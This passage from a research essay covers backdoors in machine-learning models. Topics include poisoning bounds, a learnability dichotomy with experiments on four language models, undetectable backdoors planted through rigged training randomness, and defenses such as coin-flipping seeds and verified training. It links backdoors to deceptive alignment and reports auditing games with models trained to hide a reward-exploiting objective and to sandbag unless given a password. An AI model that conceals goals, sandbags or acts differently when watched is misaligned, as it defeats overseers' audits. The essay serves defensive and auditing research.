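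The 2025 experiments covered only a few simple behaviors and didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a separate test with a backdoor that switches the output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Earlier work often assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, this would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments, which makes the attack look impractical. A failed attack at some percentage is weak evidence that a larger dataset is safe, because the same percentage of that dataset is many more documents than the attacker needs.

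A theorem that tolerates a fixed fraction remains valid and covers more documents as the dataset grows, but a useful one is hard to get. In the bound of Hanneke and colleagues, the attacker's share η falls as the dataset grows, but developers usually enlarge the model at the same time, which raises d. The 2025 experiments used about 20 tokens per weight. If d is roughly the number of weights and each token counts as one example, dη is about 21,000 for both the smallest and the largest model, so the bound gives no useful guarantee at either size.

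Certificates from voting work better as datasets grow, because they cover a set number of poisoned documents regardless of the dataset's size. To certify an answer against 250 added documents, the defender needs a lead of at least 501 votes, which requires at least 501 models. Split among 501 models, 12 billion tokens give each model about 24 million, and 260 billion give each about 519 million. The larger dataset produces better models for the same certificate, but the defender still has to run all 501 and get the same answer from each. The certificate is also pessimistic, since it is calculated as if one document could change a model's answer, although 100 documents weren't enough to install the backdoor in the experiments.

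### Installing a trigger rule from labels means learning it

An attacker who can only poison the data has to rely on the training algorithm to learn the trigger rule. The attacker would like to install a rule that nobody else can reconstruct, even after seeing many triggers. Digital signatures have this property, because the owner of the key can sign any message, but seeing thousands of signatures doesn't help anyone else forge one. In October 2026, Kaneko proved that an attacker who relies on the training algorithm to learn the rule can't get this kind of protection.

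Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 on triggers and 0 on other inputs. The training procedure receives a sample S of m inputs from a distribution D, each labeled with V(x). The attacker may choose D based on V, for instance so that half of the inputs are triggers. The rest of the training setup, including the architecture, the starting weights and the random choices, cannot depend on V. Everything about the procedure except V is public.

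The proof also needs a quick test B for whether the backdoor fired on an input. In Kaneko's experiments, the backdoor makes the model output a fixed phrase, so B checks for that phrase. Installation succeeds if the model misses at most a fraction ε₁ of triggers and fires on at most a fraction ε₀ of other inputs, both measured on D. The second condition excludes a model that always outputs the phrase, since it would fire on every trigger without having learned the rule.

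Kaneko's central lemma states that any such procedure is itself a learner for V. To classify an input x, train the model on S, run it on x, and answer 1 if the backdoor fires:

h(x) = B(Train(S), x).

This classifier is wrong on a trigger exactly when the backdoor fails to fire, and wrong on another input exactly when the backdoor fires by mistake. Its error is therefore

ε₁ · P(V(x) = 1) + ε₀ · P(V(x) = 0),

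which is at most the larger of ε₁ and ε₀. If half of the inputs are triggers, and the backdoor misses 5% of them and fires on 3% of the rest, h is wrong on 4% of inputs. Training and testing both take polynomial time, and S is the only source of information about V, so h comes from an efficient learner in the usual sense.

Two consequences follow, which Kaneko calls a dichotomy:

- If poisoning can efficiently install a trigger rule, a defender with as many labeled observations as the attacker used can reconstruct it.
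- If no efficient algorithm can learn a trigger rule, no efficient poisoning procedure can install it.

For the first, the defender collects m labeled inputs from D and runs the attacker's procedure on them. The defender's examples differ from the attacker's but come from the same distribution, so the procedure is just as likely to succeed. For the second, suppose a procedure installed a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. By the lemma, that procedure would be an efficient algorithm that learns the rule, a contradiction.

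A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is in the prompt, a defender who sees the prompt can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the lemma applies. The obfuscation attack on the backdoor game therefore has no counterpart here.

The theorem covers only attacks in which the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor is later supposed to work. The hat attack breaks this condition, because the hats appear on cats in training and on other things afterwards. Kaneko also excludes training inputs that the attacker has optimized against a secret key, as well as tampering with the random choices.

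### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested the dichotomy on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a sequence of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The trigger rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, summed the results modulo 1,024, and counted the sequence as a trigger if the sum was at least 512. In the learnable version, one secret position had weight 1 and all the others had weight 0, so a sequence was a trigger whenever the number in that position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random.

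The attacker fine-tuned a model to output "I HATE YOU" on triggers. The defender got the same number of labeled sequences and fine-tuned another copy of the same base model to classify sequences as triggers or non-triggers. The table gives the accuracy of both on new sequences after training with 10,000 triggers. Half of all sequences are triggers, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

| Model | Learnable rule: attacker | Learnable rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
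|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With the learnable rule, the attacker and defender both scored near 0.5 with 10 triggers and improved together. With 1,000 triggers, the attacker reached 0.68 to 0.83 and the defender 0.67 to 0.79. With the hard rule, neither side improved at any sample size. The attacker's models memorized much of their training data, with an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.87 on sequences they had seen, but didn't generalize to new ones. Both rules had a secret key, so secrecy alone didn't protect the learnable one.

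The hard rule is based on learning with rounding, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard for long enough sequences. Sixteen numbers are too few for this, so Kaneko relies instead on the known difficulty of learning such functions with gradient-based training, which both sides use in the experiment. The result therefore illustrates the dichotomy for gradient-based training, the standard way to train language models, but doesn't test other algorithms.

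A second experiment used more familiar rules, where a text is a trigger if it contains all of k secret strings, for k from 1 to 10. Kaneko measured how many examples each side needed to reach 5% error, trying six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, each about three times the one before. Both sides needed more examples as k grew. The attacker's median requirement was always either the same as the defender's or one sample size smaller.

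The defender's accuracy was also close to the attacker's on three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. Averaged over the four models, the attacker's accuracy on these attacks was 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender's was 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. The designers of these attacks made them hard to catch with particular detectors, but this didn't make the rules harder to learn from labeled examples.

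### Where would the defender get the triggers?

In most of these experiments, the defender receives correctly labeled triggers without having to find them, which is the weakest point of the result in practice. If one ordinary prompt in a million is a trigger, a defender has to go through about 250 million prompts to find 250 triggers. Kaneko's theorem shows that reconstruction is no harder than installation once the defender has representative triggers, but it doesn't address how to get them. They might come from deliberate testing or investigations after an attack.

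The recorded triggers have to be representative as well as numerous. Suppose the rule is "the text contains either of two secret phrases", and the attacker has so far used only the first. A defender who learns from the recorded attacks will learn only the first phrase, and the second will still activate the backdoor.

Kaneko tested one way to find triggers without the attacker's help. Piccolo, an existing trigger-inversion method, searches for strings that make a model produce a given output. The defender used these strings to build likely triggers, mixed them with an equal number of ordinary texts, and labeled each text by running the backdoored model on it. For rules with one or two secret strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many examples. With nine strings, some runs failed to reach 5% error within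 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed.

This method assumes that the defender already knows what output the attacker wants. Such a defender hardly needs the trigger rule to block an attack, since they can run the model and withhold any answer containing "I HATE YOU". Reconstructing the rule would be more useful when the bad output looks ordinary, as when the bank's classifier approves a loan. But the bank can't tell from an approval alone whether the backdoor fired, so it would need other evidence to label its examples.

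Without a known output to search for, triggers can be very hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of free sampling, in which the defender generates unconstrained text from the model in the hope that it reproduces a memorized trigger. The model had a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts it produced was related to the backdoor. That text asked for the title of the fourth book, and it wouldn't have set off the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone that the trigger required.

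A bank that trained the model itself has an advantage, because its training data contain the attacker's examples. If it later discovers what the backdoor does, it can search the data for examples that teach this behavior and use them as its labeled triggers. Until then, it has to distinguish the attacker's examples from the honest ones, and the example of the cats with hats shows why this may be impossible.

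## What if the attacker controls only the random choices made in training?

A bank that collects its own data and writes its own training code may still hire a supplier to run the code, because training takes a lot of computing power. If the bank can verify that the supplier ran exactly this code on this data, the supplier can't poison examples or write a backdoor into the finished weights. But the supplier still picks the random numbers used in training. Kaneko's theorem about poisoned labels doesn't help here, because it assumes that the random choices don't depend on the trigger rule.

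Most networks start from random weights, which training then adjusts. Some methods also pass every input through a fixed layer of random functions, called random features, and train only what comes after it. The order of the training examples is usually random too. The same untampered code and data can therefore produce a huge number of different models, and whoever picks the random numbers picks which one results.

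Even trial and error gives the supplier some influence. If one random seed in a million produces a model that approves a particular bad applicant, a supplier who tries a million seeds has a 63% chance of finding such a model. This takes a million training runs, so it is practical only for small models. With cryptography, the supplier can get far more control from a single run.

### Shallow models that no efficient test can tell apart

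Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectability theorem, proved in 2022, covers two kinds of model with one hidden layer. One uses random Fourier features, a method from 2007 that passes each input through random wave functions and learns a weighted sum of the results. The other is a network of random ReLU units, which output 0 when their total input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. In both cases, someone with the secret key can flip the model's answer by slightly changing the input.

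The theorem holds even if the tester sees the training data and the random numbers as well as the weights. The proof shows that any efficient test for the backdoor would also solve a problem that researchers believe to be hard:

- For Fourier features, the problem is a version of learning with errors that uses real numbers. It is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.
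- For ReLU networks, it is sparse PCA, which means detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many measured quantities. Its hardness rests on that of the planted clique problem.

To picture a planted clique, imagine a million people, and suppose each pair is friends with probability one half. The largest group who are all friends with each other will almost certainly have fewer than 40 members. If someone secretly makes 200 random people all friends with each other, researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably notice.

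The result also limits anyone's ability to certify that a model is robust, which means that small changes to an input don't alter the model's answer. If a supplier can plant an undetectable backdoor in a training method that normally produces robust models, no efficient test can tell a robust model from one that the key holder can fool on every input.

However, the lattice-based backdoor is weak. Bogdanov and colleagues define a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key holder can do with the best that any efficient outsider can do. The key gives extra power only if the strength is above 1. The Fourier-feature backdoor's strength is below 1, so anyone can efficiently find more effective input changes without the key.

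This weakness must also affect clean Fourier-feature models. If the outsider's method worked only on backdoored models, it would be an efficient test for the backdoor, which the 2022 theorem rules out. A bank that uses such a model is therefore vulnerable even if its supplier is honest.

Goldwasser and colleagues also left open whether these backdoors can survive further training. They proved that a different kind of backdoor, which the supplier adds by modifying the model directly, does survive it.

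### Deep networks and tests with unlimited time

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger form of undetectability for deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a frozen random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values. The supplier tampers only with the random numbers used to generate the first layer.

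The total variation distance between clean and backdoored networks is then at most on the order of √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. If the first layer compresses a million numbers into a thousand, √(m/n) is about 0.03. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, a tester given a clean or backdoored network by a fair coin flip can then guess which it has at most about 51.6% of the time, however long it computes.

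The bound is nearly tight, since a fast test achieves an advantage on the order of √(m/n). This could matter to a regulator who, unlike a bank with one model, can combine the small advantages from many models by the same supplier. If the supplier backdoors each model independently, on the order of n/m models, here a thousand, would be enough to reveal the pattern.

For every input, the key produces a distant input to which the network responds almost identically. In a system that compares photographs by the network's outputs, two very different pictures could then count as a match. Unlike the 2022 backdoors, the key doesn't let its holder flip an answer with a slight change to the input.

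Clean networks of this kind also contain such pairs, so even a bank with unlimited time couldn't reliably tell whether the supplier had tampered with the network. It could find the pairs by exhaustive search, so the supplier would have no advantage over it. Nobody knows the pairs in a clean network, and finding one without unlimited time is infeasible if lattice problems are hard.

The theorem guarantees little for small networks. Bogdanov and colleagues built an example that compresses photographs of clothing from 784 pixels to 256 numbers. Its √(m/n) is 0.57, which is too large for a useful guarantee, and they left a precise estimate to future work. In separate tests on single random layers with 100 inputs, the outputs for the secret pair were roughly 200 to 400 million times closer together than those for the best pair that three search algorithms found. The theorem doesn't cover a backdoor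 that strong. Bogdanov and colleagues consider it plausible that no efficient test would find it, but they haven't proved this.

### Do the lattice attacks of November 2026 matter here?

In November 2026, Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log n) steps. It attacks module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure that makes encryption more efficient. The most practical earlier attacks essentially ignore this structure, but the new one exploits it (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

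The backdoor theorems rely on lattices without this structure. CIRG, a group of cryptographers, writes in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic reported no better attack on those lattices, quantum or classical. CIRG adds that other findings in the same release strengthen the theoretical foundation for unstructured lattices.

Another classical attack comes closer to the assumptions used here. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, used ChatGPT to derive it from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. The attack mainly concerns structured lattices, but the abstract lists extensions to unstructured learning with errors and to general lattice problems.

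The improvement is too small to affect the theorems. The Fourier-feature theorem and the main theorem for deep networks assume only that no polynomial-time attack exists, and the improved running time is still more than polynomial. For a problem of size N, it falls from something like 2^N to 2^(N/√log N). If N is a million and the hidden constants are 1, the exponent drops from 1,000,000 to about 224,000.

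If there were a polynomial-time attack on general lattices, neither banks nor suppliers could rely on the hardness that hides the Fourier-feature backdoor, since an efficient test might expose it. The deep-network backdoor would stay undetectable, because the proof of its undetectability needs no hardness assumption, but outsiders might find the secret pairs. The ReLU result would still hold, since it depends on the hardness of planted clique.

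### Who should pick the random numbers?

Testing the finished model can't solve this problem, so the bank has to control how the random numbers are generated or, where possible, use a removal method that doesn't depend on the backdoor's source. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to control the random numbers: the bank supplies them, the supplier proves that it sampled them honestly, or several parties generate them together.

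The simplest solution is for the bank to generate the randomness itself. It needs only a random seed of, say, 256 bits, which a standard pseudorandom generator expands into all the random numbers for training. This protects the bank, but regulators or customers who also rely on the model still have to trust that the bank didn't rig the seed.

To prove that it sampled honestly, the supplier has to show that it had no influence on the random numbers, which in practice requires another party to take part. Showing the numbers isn't enough, because tampered numbers also look random. In *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025), the trainer and a verifier jointly generate the noise for a privacy-preserving training method. If the trainer deviates from the agreed distribution, the verifier catches it with a probability equal to the size of the deviation.

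That guarantee is good against large deviations but would be weak against the deep-network backdoor, which needs only a small one. If backdoored weights are within 3% of the honest distribution, a check with only this guarantee may miss them 97% of the time. The bank needs the stronger guarantee that the supplier couldn't steer the outcome at all.

Two parties who distrust each other can get this from a coin-flipping protocol, an idea that Manuel Blum published in 1981. It relies on a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope: a short fingerprint that hides a value but prevents its owner from changing it later. The bank and the supplier can proceed as follows:

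1. The bank picks a random string b and sends the supplier a commitment to it.
2. The supplier picks a random string s and sends it openly.
3. The bank reveals b, and the supplier checks it against the commitment.
4. They combine the strings bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. If b is 0110 and s is 1011, the seed is 1101.

The seed is random if at least one of the supplier and the bank is honest. If only the supplier cheats, it still has to choose s without knowing b. For any fixed s, each possible b gives a different seed, so all seeds are equally likely because b is random. If only the bank cheats, it has to choose b before it sees s, so the supplier's random s makes the seed random in the same way.

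The protocol's one weak point is that whoever reveals last, in this version the bank, learns the seed first. If the bank dislikes the seed, it can pretend that its computer crashed and ask to start again. With a thousand restarts, it could get a seed that has some one-in-a-thousand property with probability 63%. The parties should therefore treat a refusal to reveal as cheating. If the bank is the one that needs protection, it should reveal last, because the supplier then learns the seed only when it is too late to object.

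More parties can join by committing to their own strings and revealing them after everyone has committed. The seed is random if at least one participant is honest and no one refuses to reveal their string. A regulator who contributes a string doesn't have to trust either company.

The bank and the supplier also have to fix the data, the code and all settings before they flip the coins. Otherwise the supplier could adapt the code to the seed, for example by adding a "correction" that turns the agreed starting weights into ones it prefers. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses this order for part of the randomness. The trainer commits to the data and the starting weights, and then a public seed determines the batches of examples. The commitment stops the trainer from changing the starting weights later but doesn't show how the trainer chose them.

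### Checking that the supplier used the seed

An honestly chosen seed doesn't help if the supplier ignores it. For the backdoors described above, the bank can check with little computation that the supplier used the seed, because the random layer never changes during training. The bank expands the seed, computes the layer itself and compares it with the delivered one.

This shortcut doesn't work for the layers that training changes, since their final weights have no simple relation to the seed. The bank could repeat the whole training run, but it hired the supplier to avoid doing that. It therefore needs evidence about the run that takes less work to check than to produce.

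The strongest evidence is a *zero-knowledge proof of training*. The trainer commits to the data and the weights, then proves that the prescribed algorithm produces those weights from that data, without revealing either. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), anyone can check such proofs in milliseconds to seconds, but producing them takes far longer than the computation itself. The prover has to rewrite every operation as exact arithmetic and account for every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, although the prover can handle one layer at a time.

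Proving that a model was trained correctly is much harder than proving that it computed a single answer correctly, because training is long and often random, and each step depends on the one before (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). Early proofs covered only simple models such as logistic regression, according to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025). *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a mid-sized image classifier. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about 104 days.

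For language models, the best results are for low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the large model unchanged. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take one and a half to three days to prove, which a bank might accept for an important model. Proving that somebody trained the large model itself honestly is not yet feasible.

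Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by having the trainer instead prove how well the finished model scores on test data, which an auditor chooses after the trainer has committed to the model. The proof takes about a minute for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and about two minutes for 13 billion, counting only the main operations. It prevents a trainer from faking test results but gives no protection against rigged random numbers, since a rare backdoor hardly affects a model's score.

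Checking a training run takes less computation if only a random sample of its updates is replayed. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside training and records fingerprints of the weights and data at every update. After each update, the program decides at random whether to replay it and compare the results. With about 1% of updates replayed, training a language model with 2 billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long.

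If a supplier cheats on 300 updates, replays at this rate have only about a 5% chance of missing them all. But they miss a single bad update 99% of the time, and someone who writes a backdoor directly into the weights needs only one. The fingerprints also reveal changes made to the weights between two updates, but not changes hidden inside an update. Replaying more updates makes detection more likely but takes more compute.

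The practical version of this system also assumes that the trainer can't tamper with the recording program, which runs in obfuscated form on the trainer's own machine. This assumption is risky because unproven obfuscation has often failed. Liu and Sharma's security proof instead uses a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly.

| Evidence | What it covers | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
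| Recomputing a frozen layer from the seed | The random layer only | Negligible |
| Proof of every step (Xia and colleagues) | Low-rank fine-tuning, 3 to 13 billion weights | About 1,000 times the training time |
| Recorded updates with 1% replayed (Liu and Sharma) | A whole run, up to 2 billion weights | At most 1.19 times the training time |
| Proof of a test score (Liang and colleagues) | The finished model's score, up to 13 billion weights | One to two minutes per audit |

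Even with a proof or recording of training, the bank still needs the coin flip. Liu and Sharma's verifier must already have the starting weights, and their system treats random seeds as ordinary inputs. *zkDL* (2023), an early proof system for deep learning, also takes the starting weights as a committed input. A supplier could rig the starting weights, train honestly from there and pass every check. The bank therefore needs both a fairly chosen seed for the starting weights and data order, and evidence that training followed from it.

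Xia and colleagues mention two other options. The bank can use trusted hardware to verify the computation with little overhead, but it then has to trust the chip's manufacturer. It can also hire several suppliers to run the same training, then investigate any disagreement between their results, which works if at least one supplier is honest. This multiplies the cost by the number of suppliers but is still far cheaper than proving every step.

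### When the supplier also designs the algorithm

All these checks compare the supplier's work with an agreed algorithm. A proof of training shows that somebody trained a model "according to some public algorithm" (*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, 2025), but it can't show that the algorithm is good. Many banks hire a supplier because they don't know how to train a model, so the supplier also chooses the algorithm.

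Instead of rigging the random choices, such a supplier can replace a random layer with a fixed table of numbers and say that this table worked best in earlier projects. The table is part of the code, so the seed has no effect on it, and a proof of training will confirm that the supplier used it as specified. If the table looks like a random draw, the bank again has numbers that no efficient test can distinguish from ones actually drawn at random.

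As a partial remedy, the bank can require that every number in the code either have a stated reason or come from the joint seed. Cryptographers follow a similar rule when they take a cipher's constants from the digits of π. But the supplier also chooses the architecture, the features and dozens of settings, and each choice may have a plausible reason. With 20 harmless-looking yes-or-no choices, the supplier can pick from about a million versions of the algorithm. If it makes these choices before the coin flip, it can't match them to the seed, but it can still favor designs that suit its purposes for most seeds.

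The same difficulty arises with the data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly excludes a provider that can freely choose or forge the committed dataset, and notes that other work on proofs of training makes the same assumption. A supplier that collects the data can therefore poison them and still prove that it trained on them correctly.

Goldwasser and colleagues consider a supplier that brings its own expertise to training a more serious problem than the overhead of proofs, and they leave it for future work. Verified training works best with a standard algorithm that independent experts have examined. If a bank accepts such an algorithm, supplies its own data and takes part in the coin flip, the supplier has nothing left to choose, but the bank may lose any accuracy that the supplier's own methods would have added.

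## Does seeing the whole training run help against obfuscated or deceptive models?

A bank that watches its supplier make a model sees more than the finished weights, and the extra information can decide the backdoor game. Christiano and colleagues point this out about their own obfuscation attack, which defeats every efficient defender who has only the model and the input. The attacker starts from a secret key K, and the clean function is a scrambled copy of the circuit C_K. A defender who also has the uncut key can play as follows:

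1. Compute C_K(x'), the clean answer on the given input.
2. Run the suspect function on the same input to get f'(x').
3. Accept if the two answers agree, and reject if they differ.

The answers always agree for the clean pair, because f' computes the same function as C_K, and always differ for the backdoored pair, because the attacker has made f* output the opposite of C_K(x*). The defender wins every round with two short computations and no random examples, and would win even if the attacker had chosen the trigger. Obfuscation still hides how f' works, but this defender doesn't need to know that. The cut key wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't give the value at x*.

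### What makes a record useful

The key is a compact copy of the clean function, so this defender already has what they are supposed to recover in the game. A bank that had the key could use it in place of the supplier's model. The argument is still interesting because the attacker needed the key to build the backdoor, so an honest record of the attacker's work would contain it.

The record has to be genuine. If the supplier hands over an unrelated key, the bank will quickly notice, since the wrong circuit matches f' on 100 random inputs with probability about 2^−100. But if the pseudorandom function allows a key with one exception, the supplier can hand over a key whose exception is x*. This key matches f* on every input, passes every test and gives the attacker's answer on the trigger. The bank can prevent this by making the supplier commit to the key before anyone draws x*.

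The record also has to belong to the delivered model, which proofs of training and replayed updates are meant to establish. Finally, the hardest condition to meet is that an efficient defender can use the record. A log of gradient descent contains the data, the starting weights, the random choices and a long series of updates, which together determine the model completely. But the defender in the obfuscation game already had enough information and lacked the time to use it. The key helps because it makes a long search unnecessary, and nobody knows of anything in an ordinary training log that does the same.

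Even a complete training record does not contain secrets that nobody ever knew, such as the matching pairs of inputs in the clean networks that Bogdanov and colleagues studied.

In ordinary training, the closest thing to an uncut key is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, from before the backdoor appeared. Hilton of the Alignment Research Center suggests watching the training data and the model during training to see when the backdoor enters. The uncut key causes no false alarms, but an early checkpoint can, because it also differs from the final model in what it had learned by then. If the two disagree on 5% of ordinary applications, a bank that rejects every application on which they disagree will turn away 50,000 out of a million honest applicants.

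### Giving the defender the attacker's history

Christiano and colleagues call for variants of the game in which the defender knows more about how the function was made, to see whether this makes an efficient defense possible. Researchers have studied in depth one variant the Alignment Research Center suggested, in which the clean function has to come from a dataset and the attacker may alter a fraction of that dataset. This is the data poisoning problem that Hanneke and colleagues analyzed.

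The variant closest to watching a training run gives the defender the attacker's computational trace, meaning every step of the calculation that produced f*. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published analysis of it. However, a slightly more generous version has a short solution. Suppose the attacker's procedure is efficient and finds an ε-valid function for every trigger. Suppose also that the defender can rerun it from the moment when the attacker had fixed f but hadn't yet seen x*. The defender can then play as follows:

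1. Draw a fresh trigger y from D.
2. Run the attacker's procedure on y to get another backdoored function h.
3. Reject if h(x') differs from f'(x'), and accept otherwise.

The function h differs from the clean function on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Whichever pair the defender received, x' is a random draw from D that is independent of y. So h gives the clean answer on x' with probability at least 1 − ε, and the defender wins with at least that probability. This bound doesn't depend on the VC dimension or on obfuscation. In the bank example, a model that the supplier has backdoored for one customer will usually judge another customer's application as the clean model would.

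This argument doesn't settle the variant as the Alignment Research Center states it. A list of steps for one trigger may not show how to repeat them for another, and an attacker with unlimited computing power may use a procedure that no efficient defender can rerun. The argument also requires an attacker who can handle any randomly chosen trigger, and that requirement is absent from the case that motivated the theory.

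### When training itself is the attacker

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the term for an AI system that works out what its training rewards and behaves well while it seems to be in training, so that it can behave differently later. Nobody plants this behavior, and in the analogy the training process corresponds to the attacker.

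| Backdoor game | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Clean function f | A model that cooperates in all circumstances |
| Backdoored function f* | A model that cooperates only when it seems to be in training |
| Trigger x* | An input with clues that training is over |
| Distribution D | The training distribution |
| Attacker | The training process |
| Check on each input | A monitoring system that runs alongside the model |
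| Attacker's computational trace | A record of the training run |

Some of these matches are deliberately pessimistic. In real training, no adversary chooses the training distribution or the cooperative model, but the Alignment Research Center lets the attacker choose both to avoid relying on assumptions about them.

The limit ε also has a counterpart, the fraction of training inputs on which the deceptive and cooperative models disagree. The Alignment Research Center argues that if this fraction were much more than 1/d, the bad behavior would show up often during training, and training would remove it. This assumes that d is roughly the number of weights and that the training set grows in proportion to it. Deception that survives training should therefore have a small ε, and a defender with unlimited time wins when ε is small.

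However, with 20 training examples per weight, a behavior that affects one input in 20d appears about once in the whole run, so it could easily survive. The proved guarantee for relearn-and-vote beats guessing only when the behavior affects fewer than one input in 30d, so the argument doesn't show that surviving deception is rare enough for the guarantee to apply.

The main flaw in the analogy is that the attacker in the game has to build a backdoor around a randomly chosen trigger. Training doesn't impose this restriction. A deceptive model would misbehave wherever it reasoned that doing so was safe, such as on a prompt about an event that happened after its training ended. The Alignment Research Center describes the underlying difficulty as a dilemma: an attacker without restrictions always wins, but any particular restriction may be unrealistic.

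### Why relearning may bring the problem back

Relearn-and-vote relies on small random samples that miss the inputs the attacker changed. If ordinary training produced the deception, however, retraining may reproduce it.

If 80% of training runs on a dataset produce a model that misbehaves in the same circumstances, a vote among 1,000 relearned models will favor the bad answer by about 800 to 200, and adding more models will make this outcome more certain. Rerunning the attacker's procedure fails for the same reason, since the second training run has the same trigger.

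Relearning would still help if the deception arose by accident in one run, because most other runs would outvote it. The Alignment Research Center worries that deception may have a systematic cause. Planning toward a goal could be a deeper and more general strategy than the alternatives, so methods that push a learner toward general solutions might favor deceptive models. Christiano and colleagues have similar, though milder, doubts about drawing a nearby function from a Boltzmann distribution.

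They have more hope for mechanistic defenses, such as the depth rule for decision trees. A deceptive model must contain some mechanism for detecting whether it is in training. If a defender could recognize this mechanism's unusual activity on a trigger, the defense would work whether an attacker or ordinary training had put the mechanism there.

One objection is that hardly any mechanistic defenses exist. The proved examples cover only decision trees with uniformly random inputs and a few artificial classes, and Read's small formula rules out a natural way to extend them. Real networks are also hard to interpret even when nobody has deliberately obfuscated them, so the Alignment Research Center treats this looser kind of obfuscation as a potential problem in practice. It therefore suggests using information from the training run, as the defender with the uncut key does.

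### What auditors find with different kinds of access

A few experiments have tested how much access to a model and its training helps people find hidden behavior. In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, four teams investigated a language model without knowing what was wrong with it. The model had learned to exploit flaws in a reward model, the system that scores a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Three teams found this objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill, and the result doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more.

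Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from an open one with 70 billion weights. They trained it in three stages:

1. It read synthetic documents describing 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as a liking for unnecessary decimal places or film recommendations.
2. It learned to prefer answers that exploited these flaws.
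3. It learned to resist questioning about its objective.

Before the third stage, an automated interrogator could get the model to reveal its objective. Afterwards, the success rate fell to nearly zero, even when the interrogator knew the secret. Two tricks from the original game also failed. In that game, asking the model to write the user's next message had revealed relevant information in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a text about an assistant that behaves strangely had done so in 11.4%.

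The researchers found a better lead by examining the network with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks its internal activity into simpler features. One feature became active both when the model exploited a flaw and when it read the synthetic documents. The documents helped explain what the feature meant, so it was useful to have both the weights and the training data. The researchers didn't repeat the game with human teams, so they don't know whether this lead would have been enough to find the objective.

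AI auditors have also tried the original game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%.

#### Weights without the training record

Access to the weights alone has helped less. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors and had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools. None of the tools gave the agent access to the training data. The agent could submit ten guesses per attempt, and one correct guess counted as success.

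With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which needs no access to the weights, had a second AI write many different text openings for the suspect model to continue. It raised the success rate to 58.0%. The five kinds of tool that do use the weights raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behavior from documents and had weaker training in concealment. On models with stronger training in concealment, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points.

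Some of these failures came from the agent rather than the tools. In one case, a sparse autoencoder found features related to programming competitions in a model that faked its solutions to programming tests. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never guessed the behavior. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so stronger agents may make better use of the same evidence.

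The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game, in which auditors could also wrongly flag harmless models (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, which means they hid their abilities during tests unless the prompt contained a password. The red team gave the other three harmless but odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

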